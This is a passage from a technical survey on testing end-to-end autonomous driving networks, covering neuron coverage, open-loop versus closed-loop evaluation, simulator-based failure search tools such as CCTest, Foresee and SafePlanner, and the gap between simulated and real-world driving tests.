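DeepTest used neuron coverage to choose which alterations to combine. Starting from 100 frames, its search raised the coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing network from 46% to 88% with 254 new images, while 7,000 images made without this guidance reached only 75%.

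However, activating a neuron doesn't show that it works correctly. The same neuron may be active when the network steers well and when it steers badly, and what matters is usually how thousands of them combine. In DeepTest, the largest of Rambo's three sub-networks had 97% coverage on the 100 original frames, so by this measure there was almost nothing left to test. Tian and colleagues argued that coverage reflects a network's behaviour because it correlates with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo, which is too weak to be much use to a tester.

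### Retraining on artificial rain and fog

Tian and colleagues also checked whether DeepTest's images could improve a network. They made rainy and foggy versions of one recording, added a random 66% of these to Epoch's original training data and retrained it. They then tested it on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those frames:

| Test images | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
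| Artificial fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | −44% |
| Artificial rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | −46% |
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | −10% |

After retraining, the steering error nearly halved in fog and rain without rising on the original images. This was encouraging, but the test was easy because the recording has 20 frames a second, so a random split puts almost identical frames into the training and test sets. The same filters also made the rain and fog in both sets. The retrained network did better in artificial rain than on the clear originals, probably because it had trained on rainy versions of this drive but not on the clear ones. Results from one network and one recording cannot show how the network would do on another road or in real rain. The experiment also measured only steering error, which can be a poor measure of how well a network drives.

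### Low error and bad driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recorded frames at several points in its training, then let it drive 25 trips. In a town and weather new to the networks, the strength of the correlation between mean squared error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

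That figure covers only the better half of the networks by steering error. Leaving out the worst ones tends to weaken a correlation, but developers mostly have to choose between reasonably good networks. In the unfamiliar town, two networks had the same error, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and finished most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A mistake at a junction lasts only a few frames, so it barely affects the average error.

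The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test data included views from side-facing cameras, because these covered what a car sees when it is off course. The researchers also tried a different measure, counting the frames in which the error exceeded a set fraction of the steering angle applied by the automated driver that had made the recordings. In 12 comparisons, this count identified the best-driving network 10 times, compared with 6 times for mean squared error.

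Ul Haq and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of two Udacity networks in each of 50 simulated scenarios. They tested each network first open-loop, on images from a correctly driven car, and then closed-loop, with the network steering. A network passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The open-loop tests missed 39 of the 87 violations that appeared when the networks drove.

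In 2021 they repeated the comparison with three networks and 90 scenarios:

| Network | Passed both | Failed only closed-loop | Failed only open-loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Here the open-loop tests missed 150 of 224 violations, about two-thirds. Both tests used the same simulator and scenarios, so unrealistic images cannot explain the difference. The exact share depends on the pass marks, and it might be quite different for a modern production network. The networks in this study drove poorly, straying too far in more than 80% of runs. They were trained on real video but tested in simulated scenes that included snow and fog.

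### How small errors accumulate

In one of these scenarios, the network's error was below 1° in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Such a result needs only a small error that persists. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second with its heading 1° off the direction of the lane. It drifts sideways by

$$20 \times \sin 1° \approx 0.35 \text{ metres per second}$$

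A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it touches the line after about 2.4 seconds. If the front wheels are 1° off instead, the heading error keeps growing, and a car with 2.8 metres between its axles would touch the line in about 0.8 seconds, ignoring tyre slip.

An open-loop test does not show the drift that a constant 1° steering error would cause. A human kept the recorded car in its lane, so each new frame puts the network back in the centre, whatever error it made on the last one. Errors of 1° that alternate between left and right would look equally large in the test, although on the road they would mostly cancel out.

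When the network drives, it can correct the car's drift if it has learned to. But imitation learning teaches it mainly what to do in places where the human drove. As the car drifts, its camera captures views that are rare in the training data, which makes further errors more likely.

The theory of imitation learning puts a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose that, in situations like those in the recordings, the network makes a mistake with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong as well. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ then leads to $T-t+1$ mistakes in total, so

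$$\text{expected mistakes} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The upper limit on the average number of mistakes in closed-loop driving grows roughly with the square of the driving time. If a network makes ten decisions a second and the chance of a mistake at each one, $\varepsilon$, is 0.001, an open-loop test would find an average of 0.1 mistakes in ten seconds and 0.2 in twenty. The closed-loop limits for the same times are about 5 and 20. A network that recovers from each mistake stays close to the open-loop figures, so NVIDIA's team added off-centre views to its training data in 2016 to teach its network to recover.

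### Newer open-loop scores

End-to-end models that produce a path were long usually scored by the distance between that path and the human driver's. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a study for the supplier Bosch, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant relation between this distance and closed-loop driving performance across seven methods. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures they list give about −0.14. They also cite work from 2024 in which a simple network matched the best distance scores on nuScenes using only the car's speed and acceleration.

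NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, instead checks what would happen if the car followed the proposed path for four seconds while everyone else moved as recorded. It combines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, TTC for keeping a safe time gap before any collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A path that leaves the road scores zero. One that is perfect except for a progress score of 0.6 gets 0.83.

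Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight methods that had both a NAVSIM score and a closed-loop score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, much higher than any found using distance from the human path. Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. Collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight methods scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it.

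The rankings differed most for a method called SafeDrive, which had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM but only fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues think its caution led to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the Bench2Drive rules used for these results record slow driving separately and relax the time limit.

Eight methods are a small sample. They differ in sensors and training data as well as planning, and a single method's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs. The newer score seems reasonable for ranking different designs in a simulator, but developers who retrain a network need to compare versions of one design, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo found in 2025 that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way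 as it scaled up one family of models. However, retraining can improve a network's open-loop scores while making its closed-loop driving worse.

### What open-loop tests are good for

A network that fails an open-loop test is likely to drive badly too. In the 2021 experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues, networks failed the open-loop test in 76 scenarios, and in 74 of those they also strayed too far when they drove. In the other two, the road was too short for the car to drift that far. Simulating a single scenario took as long as 20 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer, so a developer can save time by rejecting a network with large open-loop errors before simulating it.

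A pass on the open-loop test is much less informative than a failure. The researchers looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which a developer could rely on the open-loop result and skip the closed-loop test. Their best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only about 71% of the time.

Open-loop tests are also useful for finding regressions. In a closed-loop test, the old and new versions soon receive different images, so a slightly worse score may be due to chance. On a recording, both versions process the same frames, so a developer can list every pedestrian that the old detector found and the new one misses. The list covers only what the car's cameras recorded, and if a careful human was driving, the recording will include few of the views that a drifting car would encounter.

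## Searching simulators for failures

A closed-loop simulator can show a car drifting out of its lane or braking too late, but somebody has to choose the scenarios. Few scenarios in ordinary traffic end in failure, so testers usually have a program search for ones that do.

### The search loop

Take the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The tester describes the scenario by numbers that a program can change, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, her distance from the car when she steps out and the height of the sun. The program then works through a loop:

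1. It chooses a value for each parameter and builds the scenario in the simulator.
2. It lets the system under test drive through the scenario.
3. It scores how close the run came to breaking a requirement.
4. It changes the parameters, usually starting from the runs that came closest, and goes back to step 2.

The loop needs a score because a pass or fail result alone doesn't show where to search next. A car that stops five metres short of the pedestrian and one that stops half a metre short have both passed, but the search is more likely to find a crash by varying the second run.

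The simplest score, used in subset simulation, is the smallest gap between the car and anything it might hit. Another is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres from a stationary lorry and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds, as does a car one metre away creeping forward at half a metre per second. The choice of score therefore affects which kinds of failure the search finds.

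### Crashes that braking cannot prevent

If the score is only the smallest gap, the search will move the pedestrian closer and closer to the car until no driver could stop in time. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, starts to brake after half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 13.3 \text{ metres}$$

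Braking cannot save a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead, but it can save one who steps out at 14 metres. Compare this car with one that is slightly slower to react:

| Pedestrian steps out at | Car brakes after 0.5 s | Car brakes after 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Hits her at 4.0 m/s | Hits her at 5.3 m/s |
| 14 m | Stops 0.7 m short | Hits her at 2.0 m/s |
| 30 m | Stops 16.7 m short | Stops 15.7 m short |

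At 12 metres both cars hit her, so a crash there doesn't show a fault in the driving network, although the impact speed is still informative. At 30 metres a car would hit her only if it waited almost 2.2 seconds before braking. The test at 14 metres is the only one in which one car hits her and the other doesn't. Developers therefore learn most from tests in which a crash is only just avoidable.

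Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on what the tester assumes. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 21.7 metres to stop on a wet road that halves its braking. On a dry road, if it had slowed to 8 metres per second because of the parked van, it would have needed 9.3 metres and could have stopped for the pedestrian at 12. If the test starts with the car at 10 metres per second, the collision is classed as unavoidable, even though the network could have prevented it by driving more slowly past the van.

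Researchers differ on whether to count crashes that the driving system could not have avoided. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a method that counted every collision, including some that turned out to be the pedestrian's fault. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) leaves out crashes that the driving system could not have prevented, crashes in which another road user hits the car from the side or rear, and repeated contact with the same obstacle. These exclusions seem reasonable, but leaving out rear collisions could hide a real fault, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

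*Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses a score to guide the search towards the boundary between collisions and near-collisions, where a small change in the car's control would have altered the outcome.

### CCTest

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) went further by calculating before each run whether a safe response existed. Their method, critical configuration testing (CCTest), focuses on places where a car has to choose between waiting and going, such as junctions and merges. It needs only two other vehicles, one approaching on a conflicting path and one stationary beyond the junction.

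Suppose the tested car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from a 20-metre-long crossing, with the brakes and reaction time from the earlier example. It needs 13.3 metres to stop, so it can safely wait. If it instead accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, it clears the crossing after 2.75 seconds at a speed of 15.5 metres per second. In that time, a vehicle approaching at 15 metres per second covers 41 metres. The tested car then needs about 28 metres to stop behind the stationary vehicle.

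The hardest test in which going is still safe therefore puts the approaching vehicle 41 metres from the crossing and the stationary one 28 metres beyond the crossing. In this test the car can safely wait or go, so any crash is the fault of its driving system. The test generator also tries distances on either side of these values, with extra tests where the car switches from waiting to going.

In 2024 the researchers tested four modular systems: Apollo, Autoware and the driving systems built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They found accidents, software failures and traffic violations. The accidents happened mainly because the systems overestimated what the car could do when it switched from approaching a junction to crossing it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive,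 which had all driven in CARLA before. All four had safety problems, including accidents, unintended changes of route and leaving the road. Their top speeds were 4.0 to 6.5 metres per second, and the researchers warn that such low speeds can hide flaws.

The end-to-end models had no stated braking distance, so the researchers measured it by moving an obstacle further away until the car stopped in time. The result depends on how the model drives as well as on the car's brakes. A network that always brakes late would get a longer braking distance and therefore easier tests.

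A neural network that passes the hardest cases may still fail easier ones. If a safe response exists in a hard case, one also exists in an easier case, but the network may not find it. For example, a detector could recognise a pedestrian at 14 metres and miss her at 25 metres, where she takes up fewer pixels.

Li and colleagues compared CCTest with the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores driving along set routes:

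$$\text{score} = R \times \prod_i p_i^{\,n_i}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_i$ is the number of incidents of type $i$ and $p_i$ is the penalty for each. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 35.

The score is the same whether or not the car could have avoided the pedestrian. In one of the benchmark's staged situations, a pedestrian starts to cross 12 metres ahead, plus 1.5 metres for each lane between the car and the right shoulder. With the brakes and reaction time used above, a car travelling at 10 metres per second could not stop within 12 metres, but one travelling at 6.5 metres per second would need only 6.8 metres. So the same test can be impossible for one system and easy for a slower one.

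### What the search methods change

In their review for a carmaker, Song and colleagues sorted 16 methods for testing end-to-end systems by technique. Eight rely on searches or constraints, four on reinforcement learning, two on generative models and two on altered images or clothing. The main families differ in what they change and where the effort goes:

| Method | What changes between or during runs | Main cost |
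|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Every parameter, independently of earlier results | Many runs that find nothing |
| Evolutionary search | Combinations and altered copies of the scenarios that scored worst | Many rounds, each waiting for the last one's scores |
| Fuzzing | Many variations on a valid starting scenario, often guided by earlier results | Many runs, plus checks that the variations are valid |
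| Reinforcement learning | Other road users' actions, or the surroundings, step by step as the car drives | Training the program that causes the trouble |
| Generative models | Whole traffic movements, images or videos | Training data, computing power and checks on the output |

The categories overlap, and many fuzzers use evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning differs somewhat because the simulated road users can react to the car. One method from 2023 trains a simulated pedestrian by rewarding it for collisions. It may expose a weakness that a fixed script would miss, but it may also learn to run into cars in ways that real people almost never do.

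The number of possible scenarios limits all these methods. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations, and at half a minute per run a single simulator would need about 9,500 years to try them all. EpiTESTER, one of the methods that Song and colleagues describe, temporarily holds constant the parameters that a trained model rates as less important. This saves runs, but it could also hold constant the parameter that matters, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat.

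Another way to save runs is to predict which tests will fail. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, studied 6,122 tests of a lane-keeping system in the BeamNG simulator. Each test was a road drawn through a list of points, and it failed if the car left its lane. Predictions were best when they used both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour, such as its speed and steering. The car's behaviour is known only once the test has started, but the road's shape alone can help to choose new tests. A tester who has retrained a network could perhaps use the old version's behaviour as a guide to the new one's.

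A search can also produce failures by making other road users behave strangely. A common remedy is to learn normal behaviour from recorded traffic. OSG, another method in the review by Song and colleagues, trains a model to estimate how natural a scenario is, then searches for scenarios that are both natural and risky. This should rule out cars that swerve wildly for no reason. But if the limit is too strict, it will also rule out rare things that real drivers do, such as reversing along a slip road, which are part of the long tail.

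### Foresee: starting from near misses

Most searches run a whole scenario each time, even if only a few seconds of it are dangerous. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool called Foresee that searches crash-free runs for near misses and tests small variations on those moments.

Foresee notes which vehicles came within 10 metres of the tested car and which pedestrians came within 50. It checks whether their paths crossed the car's, or would have come close if the car had moved slightly differently. It then ranks the moments by risk and extracts a clip of a few seconds around each of the riskiest. The next step is local fuzzing, which means making many small changes around one point. Foresee makes four altered copies of each clip, by replacing a nearby road user with a similar one or changing the steering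 of the nearest vehicle, and runs them.

The researchers tested InterFuser and Transfuser on 120 routes in one CARLA town. They removed the routes on which a system had crashed without any changes, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. They then compared Foresee with two other ways of choosing which moments to alter. One chose them at random. The other used SelfOracle, an earlier failure predictor that learns to reconstruct ordinary camera images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of danger. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per route, the average numbers of collisions over three repetitions were:

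| System | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| Transfuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 53.3 | 88.3 | 122.0 |

Across both systems, Foresee found 128.70% more collisions than random choice and 38.09% more than SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. For Transfuser, the increase over random choice was 37%, which the researchers describe as a very small effect compared with the variation in their results. They also report that Foresee was 2.49 times faster than random choice, but they measured speed by the area under a curve of collisions against time, so this figure partly reflects the higher number of collisions.

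To see how much Foresee missed, the researchers also ran an exhaustive search, altering clips around almost every second of InterFuser's routes. It found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours. Foresee therefore found about four times as many collisions per hour, but only 40% as many in total. A developer with a limited budget would probably accept that trade, but one trying to show that few failures remain might not.

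Foresee also found failures that a broader search had missed. DriveFuzz, a fuzzer from 2022, changes whole scenarios and uses the car's physical behaviour and traffic rules to guide its search. In two rounds on the same routes, DriveFuzz found 33 failures with InterFuser and 37 with Transfuser. On the routes where DriveFuzz had found none, Foresee found another 31 and 17, increases of 93.94% and 45.95%. Using both tools took more simulator runs than using DriveFuzz alone, so part of the gain may come from extra testing. DriveFuzz's second round also found another 15 InterFuser failures.

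On four other maps, Foresee found 291 collisions involving the two systems. In a smaller test of Apollo, it found 30 failures, including five in which the car only got stuck. Most of the others began when a nearby vehicle moved into Apollo's lane. The planner made the car swerve, the controller overcorrected, and the car wobbled more and more until it hit a wall, pole or bench. Isolating the moment of the near miss made this chain of events easy to reproduce.

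It is less clear how many of Foresee's collisions were avoidable. Naziri and colleagues describe their changes as small, but they also say the tool can give the nearest vehicle any steering angle in the simulator's range. If that vehicle suddenly turns into the car being tested, the car may have no safe response. Side collisions were the most common type, accounting for 181 of the 291 collisions on the other maps. The counting rules in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* would exclude any that the other vehicle caused.

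This could also affect the comparison with random selection. All the methods used the same kinds of change, but Foresee picked moments when another road user was close, which is when a sudden swerve is hardest to avoid. The researchers checked whether extreme starting conditions alone explained the failures. No single value of distance, speed or time to collision did, and some failures began with the vehicles far apart. This suggests that the collisions were not trivial, but it doesn't show that the tested car could have prevented them.

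### SafePlanner: 520 failures and 15 causes

A search that finds one failure tends to find many copies of it, because each new scenario is a variation on the last. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can inflate the failure count. They tested the planner of Baidu's Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system they describe as production-grade.

The planner is ordinary program code that sorts driving into situations, such as following a lane or stopping at a sign, and runs a set of procedures for each. The researchers read the code to find which changes between situations were possible. They combined 30 of these changes with 32 ways in which one nearby vehicle could move, and used these combinations as starting points for an evolutionary search. The search's score combined the distance to the other vehicle with the car's position and angle in its lane.

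In 20,635 tests the search found 520 failures. The researchers sorted these into 156 groups using the planner's internal messages and the simulator's data, then traced them to 15 causes. One cause, a failure to complete turns at intersections, accounted for 88 of the 520.

Some of the faults were very specific. Apollo allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were less than 3.8 metres apart, which was the lane width on its map plus a margin of 0.3 metres. At one place they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car never changed lanes and could not reach its destination. This accounted for 50 failures. In another case, Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead. Kim and colleagues put the braking distance at about 6.5 metres, so by their figures the car could have avoided a crash, but the planner favoured a comfortable path over maximum braking and the car hit the vehicle.

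The team patched four of the causes, which together accounted for 186 failures. All four problems disappeared, and the team saw no side effects in later tests. They did not fix faults in the path optimiser, partly because changes there could cause regressions. A neural planner would be harder to repair because it has no line of code, such as one setting a 3.8-metre limit, that engineers could change.

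A neural planner would also make it harder to tell whether two failures have the same cause. Researchers therefore measure diversity by what they can observe. AutoFuzz, another method in the review, favours starting scenarios that seem likely to lead to a new kind of violation. OSG searches several regions of the scenario space in parallel so that one productive region does not dominate the search. Both methods diversify the search, but scenarios that look different may still expose the same fault.

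Kim and colleagues counted collisions, standing still for too long, and failing to complete a trip as failures. At most 113 of the 520 failures were collisions. In 30 cases the car waited behind a stopped vehicle near an intersection, where Apollo does not allow lane changes. The researchers call this a failure because Apollo's documentation says the car should eventually find a way out. A tester concerned only with crashes would pass all 30 runs. Neither definition of failure is wrong, but the choice between them determines what the search looks for and what the total means.

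For the same reason, the 520 failures that SafePlanner found aren't evidence that it is a better tool than Foresee. The studies used different driving systems, simulators and definitions of failure. Naziri and colleagues cite an average of 19 violations in 360 minutes for DriveFuzz and 50 failures in 1,000 simulations for another fuzzer. Those two figures can't be compared either without knowing how long each simulation took.

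Comparing each tool with random search only partly makes up for the lack of a common standard, because the random search differs between studies. In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found four distinct faults in Apollo, while SafePlanner found ten. But the random version of Foresee still used Foresee's clips and alterations, and chose only the moments at random. A fair comparison would give each tool the same driving system, pass criteria and computing time, and count the causes of failures where researchers can identify them.

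### Scenarios from crash records

Thousands of runs are practical only in a fast simulator, and a developer may manage a few dozen on a test track. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) proposed choosing such tests from crashes that have already happened, and tried the idea with a limit of 20 scenarios.

The researchers began with 2,295 reports of crashes involving automated cars, collected by the American road safety regulator NHTSA. They removed reports whose descriptions the regulator had blacked out, then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, which left 235. A clustering program sorted these into 20 groups by road type, vehicle movements, the presence of roadworks and the written description, and the researchers built one scenario for each group.

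The language model GPT-5.2 rewrote each description to suit the simulator, then turned it into starting positions, speeds and movements. If the first run did not end in a collision, the model adjusted the scenario once, based on how close the vehicles had come.

Four scenarios produced a collision on the first run. One adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the other 16, in one case from 2.08 metres to 0.12, but more than doubled it in one of the remaining two. Three of the four collision scenarios came from crashes in roadworks, and the language model had added roadworks to the fourth by mistake. The tested driver reacted less to small obstacles than to vehicles and often hit the cones.

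A random selection of 20 crashes might well have missed this weakness, because only nine of the 235 reports involved roadworks. Sorting the crashes into groups brought rare kinds into the test set. But Parashar and Fan did not compare their method with random selection or any other method. The driver they tested was a simple rule-based policy supplied with the MetaDrive simulator, so it is unknown how much the method would find in a good driving network.

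The scenarios are also less closely based on real crashes than the method's name suggests. Three of the 20 did not fully match the type of crash they were meant to represent. For at least one group, the reports contained no useful description, so the language model invented one. The researchers also had the model replace crashes that the simulator could not reproduce. The method gives developers a varied set of plausible tests, but they should check each scenario against the original report before treating it as a reconstruction.

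### Searching again after retraining

A failure found by search can become a regression test for later versions of the network, but only if the replay recreates the same situation. Suppose a tester programs the pedestrian to step out three seconds into the run, when a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 14 metres away. A car that takes 0.6 seconds to start braking hits her. If a retrained version starts driving 0.2 seconds later, it will be 16 metres away when she steps out and will stop in time, even if it reacts no faster than before. The CARLA Leaderboard avoids this problem by starting each staged situation when the car reaches a set point.

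Even a well-designed replay covers only the old version's failures. CoCoMagic, a 2025 method that Song and colleagues describe, instead searches for scenarios in which one version breaks the rules and the other does not. It changes a scenario in a way that should affect driving predictably, then compares how the two versions respond. The search keeps starting scenarios in one group and possible changes in another, and looks for the pairs that produce the largest difference between the versions. Each comparison needs four simulator runs, because both versions must drive the scenario with and without the change.

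## Comparing simulated tests with real driving

Developers search in simulators for situations where a driving network fails, but these may not be the situations where it would fail on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes false alarms from false confidence. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen on the road. It wastes engineering time, and developers may retrain the network to fix a problem it doesn't have. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than reality, so the network passes tests there that it would fail on the road.

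A simulated test of the pedestrian behind the parked van can differ from a real one in several ways. The simulated images may lack the glare that hides her from a real camera, or have odd textures that confuse a network trained on real video. The simulated car may brake or turn better than the real one. A simulator can also pause while the network computes, but a real car keeps moving, and at 10 metres per second it covers a metre in a tenth of a second. In the earlier braking example, that metre was the difference between hitting her and missing her. The simulated pedestrian also follows a script, so she keeps walking when a real one might see the car and stop.

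Researchers have studied some of these differences much more than others. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 84 studies that deal only with perception. Of the 179 studies that try to reduce the gap between simulation and real driving, just two emulate the timing of the car's computers.

### Mind the Gap

The most direct check is to run the same tests in simulation and on a real track. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did this in *Mind the Gap!* with a 1:16 scale electric car and a simulated copy of the car and its track. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with no traffic, and the car drove at no more than 1.4 metres per second. The researchers matched the simulated camera's lens, height and frame rate to the real camera's.

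The researchers tested three steering network designs: NVIDIA's from 2016, and Chauffeur and Epoch from the Udacity competition. They trained each design twice, once on 30 laps of manual driving on the real track and once on 30 simulated laps. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

During normal driving, steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulator and the real track, but the car's position on the track did. The real car followed a rougher path with sharper corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest this is because real images are noisier and the wheels respond to the network's output with a delay. If they had compared only steering angles, they would have concluded that the simulator matched reality well.

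The researchers then distorted the camera images while the car drove, using 19 effects such as fog, blur and low contrast at five strengths each. Each network drove one lap per combination, for a total of 285 laps in each world. The comparison below combines two of the paper's tables. Its top row is approximate because the tables differ by two laps.

| | Real car failed | Real car passed |
|---|---|---|
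| Simulated car failed | about 181 | about 18 |
| Simulated car passed | 25 | 61 |

A simulated pass was fairly unreliable, since the real car failed in 25 of those 86 cases, or 29%. When the car failed in simulation, the real car also failed about 91% of the time. That rate should be compared with the real car's failure rate across all laps, which was already 72% because the distortions were so severe.

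The total number of failures was almost the same, at 197 in simulation and 206 with the real car, but their severity differed more. On 191 laps, the real car left the track and could not get back, compared with 152 laps for the simulated car.

The simulator overstated the failures caused by another kind of distortion. The team added adversarial patterns, which are small changes to the images calculated to push the steering in one direction. These caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps but 22 of 36 real ones. Chauffeur failed 8 of its 12 simulated laps and none of its real ones. The researchers think that clean simulated images are easier to attack than noisy real ones.

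The study used a different set of weights in each world, so some of the disagreement may come from training. Some may also come from chance, because each combination had only one lap per world.

Stocco and colleagues also found a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat with the real car. They ran each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and measured how much the steering output varied. Repeating only the half of the passes with the most variation would have taken 42 laps instead of 86 and revealed 21 of the 25 real failures, missing 16%. The paper reports that this method misses 5% of severe failures, but that figure appears to be the four missed failures divided by all 86 laps.

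### Separating images from vehicle dynamics

Stocco later worked on an experiment that replaced the simulated parts one at a time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent a small car around a track with two obstacles in four set-ups. One driving system was an end-to-end network of NVIDIA's design, trained on real camera images. The other was a modular system that found obstacles by grouping readings from a depth sensor, without a neural network. On the harder of two obstacle layouts, they failed as follows:

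| Set-up | Car | Sensor data | End-to-end failures | Modular failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Real world | Real | Real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

The same simulator thus produced false alarms for one system and false confidence in the other. It modelled the car's motion poorly. Given the same commands as the real car, the simulated car travelled 30% further and turned left in a circle with a radius 45% too small. Using the real car removed those errors, but the end-to-end network still failed every run until it also received real images.

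When the researchers bypassed the modular system's sensor and gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. Its failures in real driving therefore came from detecting obstacles, which the simulated sensor had made too easy.

The direction of the error also depended on the test. In a second room with an unfamiliar background, the end-to-end network failed all three real runs but passed all three simulated ones. The researchers think the simulator probably did not reproduce the visual change that made the network fail.

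The numbers are small, so the difference between two failures in eight runs and four could easily be due to chance. The simulator's graphics were also fairly basic, and the network had never trained on simulated images. Better graphics, or simulated images in the training data, might reduce the number of false alarms.

### From a model car to a full-size one

A scale model has real sensors, motors and delays, but its physics are different. Scaled up 16 times, the speed of the car in "Mind the Gap" would be 22 metres per second, or about 80 kilometres per hour. Consider a bend with a radius of one metre, which would become 16 metres. The sideways acceleration in the bend is

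$$a = \frac{v^2}{r}: \qquad \frac{1.4^2}{1} \approx 2 \text{ m/s}^2 \quad\text{for the model}, \qquad \frac{22.4^2}{16} \approx 31 \text{ m/s}^2 \quad\text{at full size}$$

The second figure is more than three times the acceleration due to gravity, far beyond what ordinary tyres can provide. So a model car can take a bend where a full-size car at the equivalent speed would slide off the road. Tests with model cars also provide little information about suspension, long braking distances or dense traffic. Only one of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues examines whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

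The better test is to repeat simulated scenarios with a full-size car. The review lists a study by Fremont and others that specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones on a real vehicle. It also counts 28 studies of vehicle-in-the-loop testing on roads, in which a real vehicle responds to partly or fully virtual surroundings. This lets testers check the brakes and steering without endangering a pedestrian. But if the sensor data are simulated, the test can still produce false alarms like those the end-to-end network had in the 2025 experiment.

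### When the same test gives different results

A simulated test can also pass on one run and fail on the next although nothing has changed. Software engineers call such tests flaky. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues reported in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) that 1% to 5% of their simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a later study by Osikowicz and others classed a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA as potentially flaky.

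A simulator should give the same result every time it runs with the same random seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the reasons it may not. With concurrency, several parts of the program run at once and may finish in a different order each time. A closed-loop test can then magnify even a tiny difference in one image.

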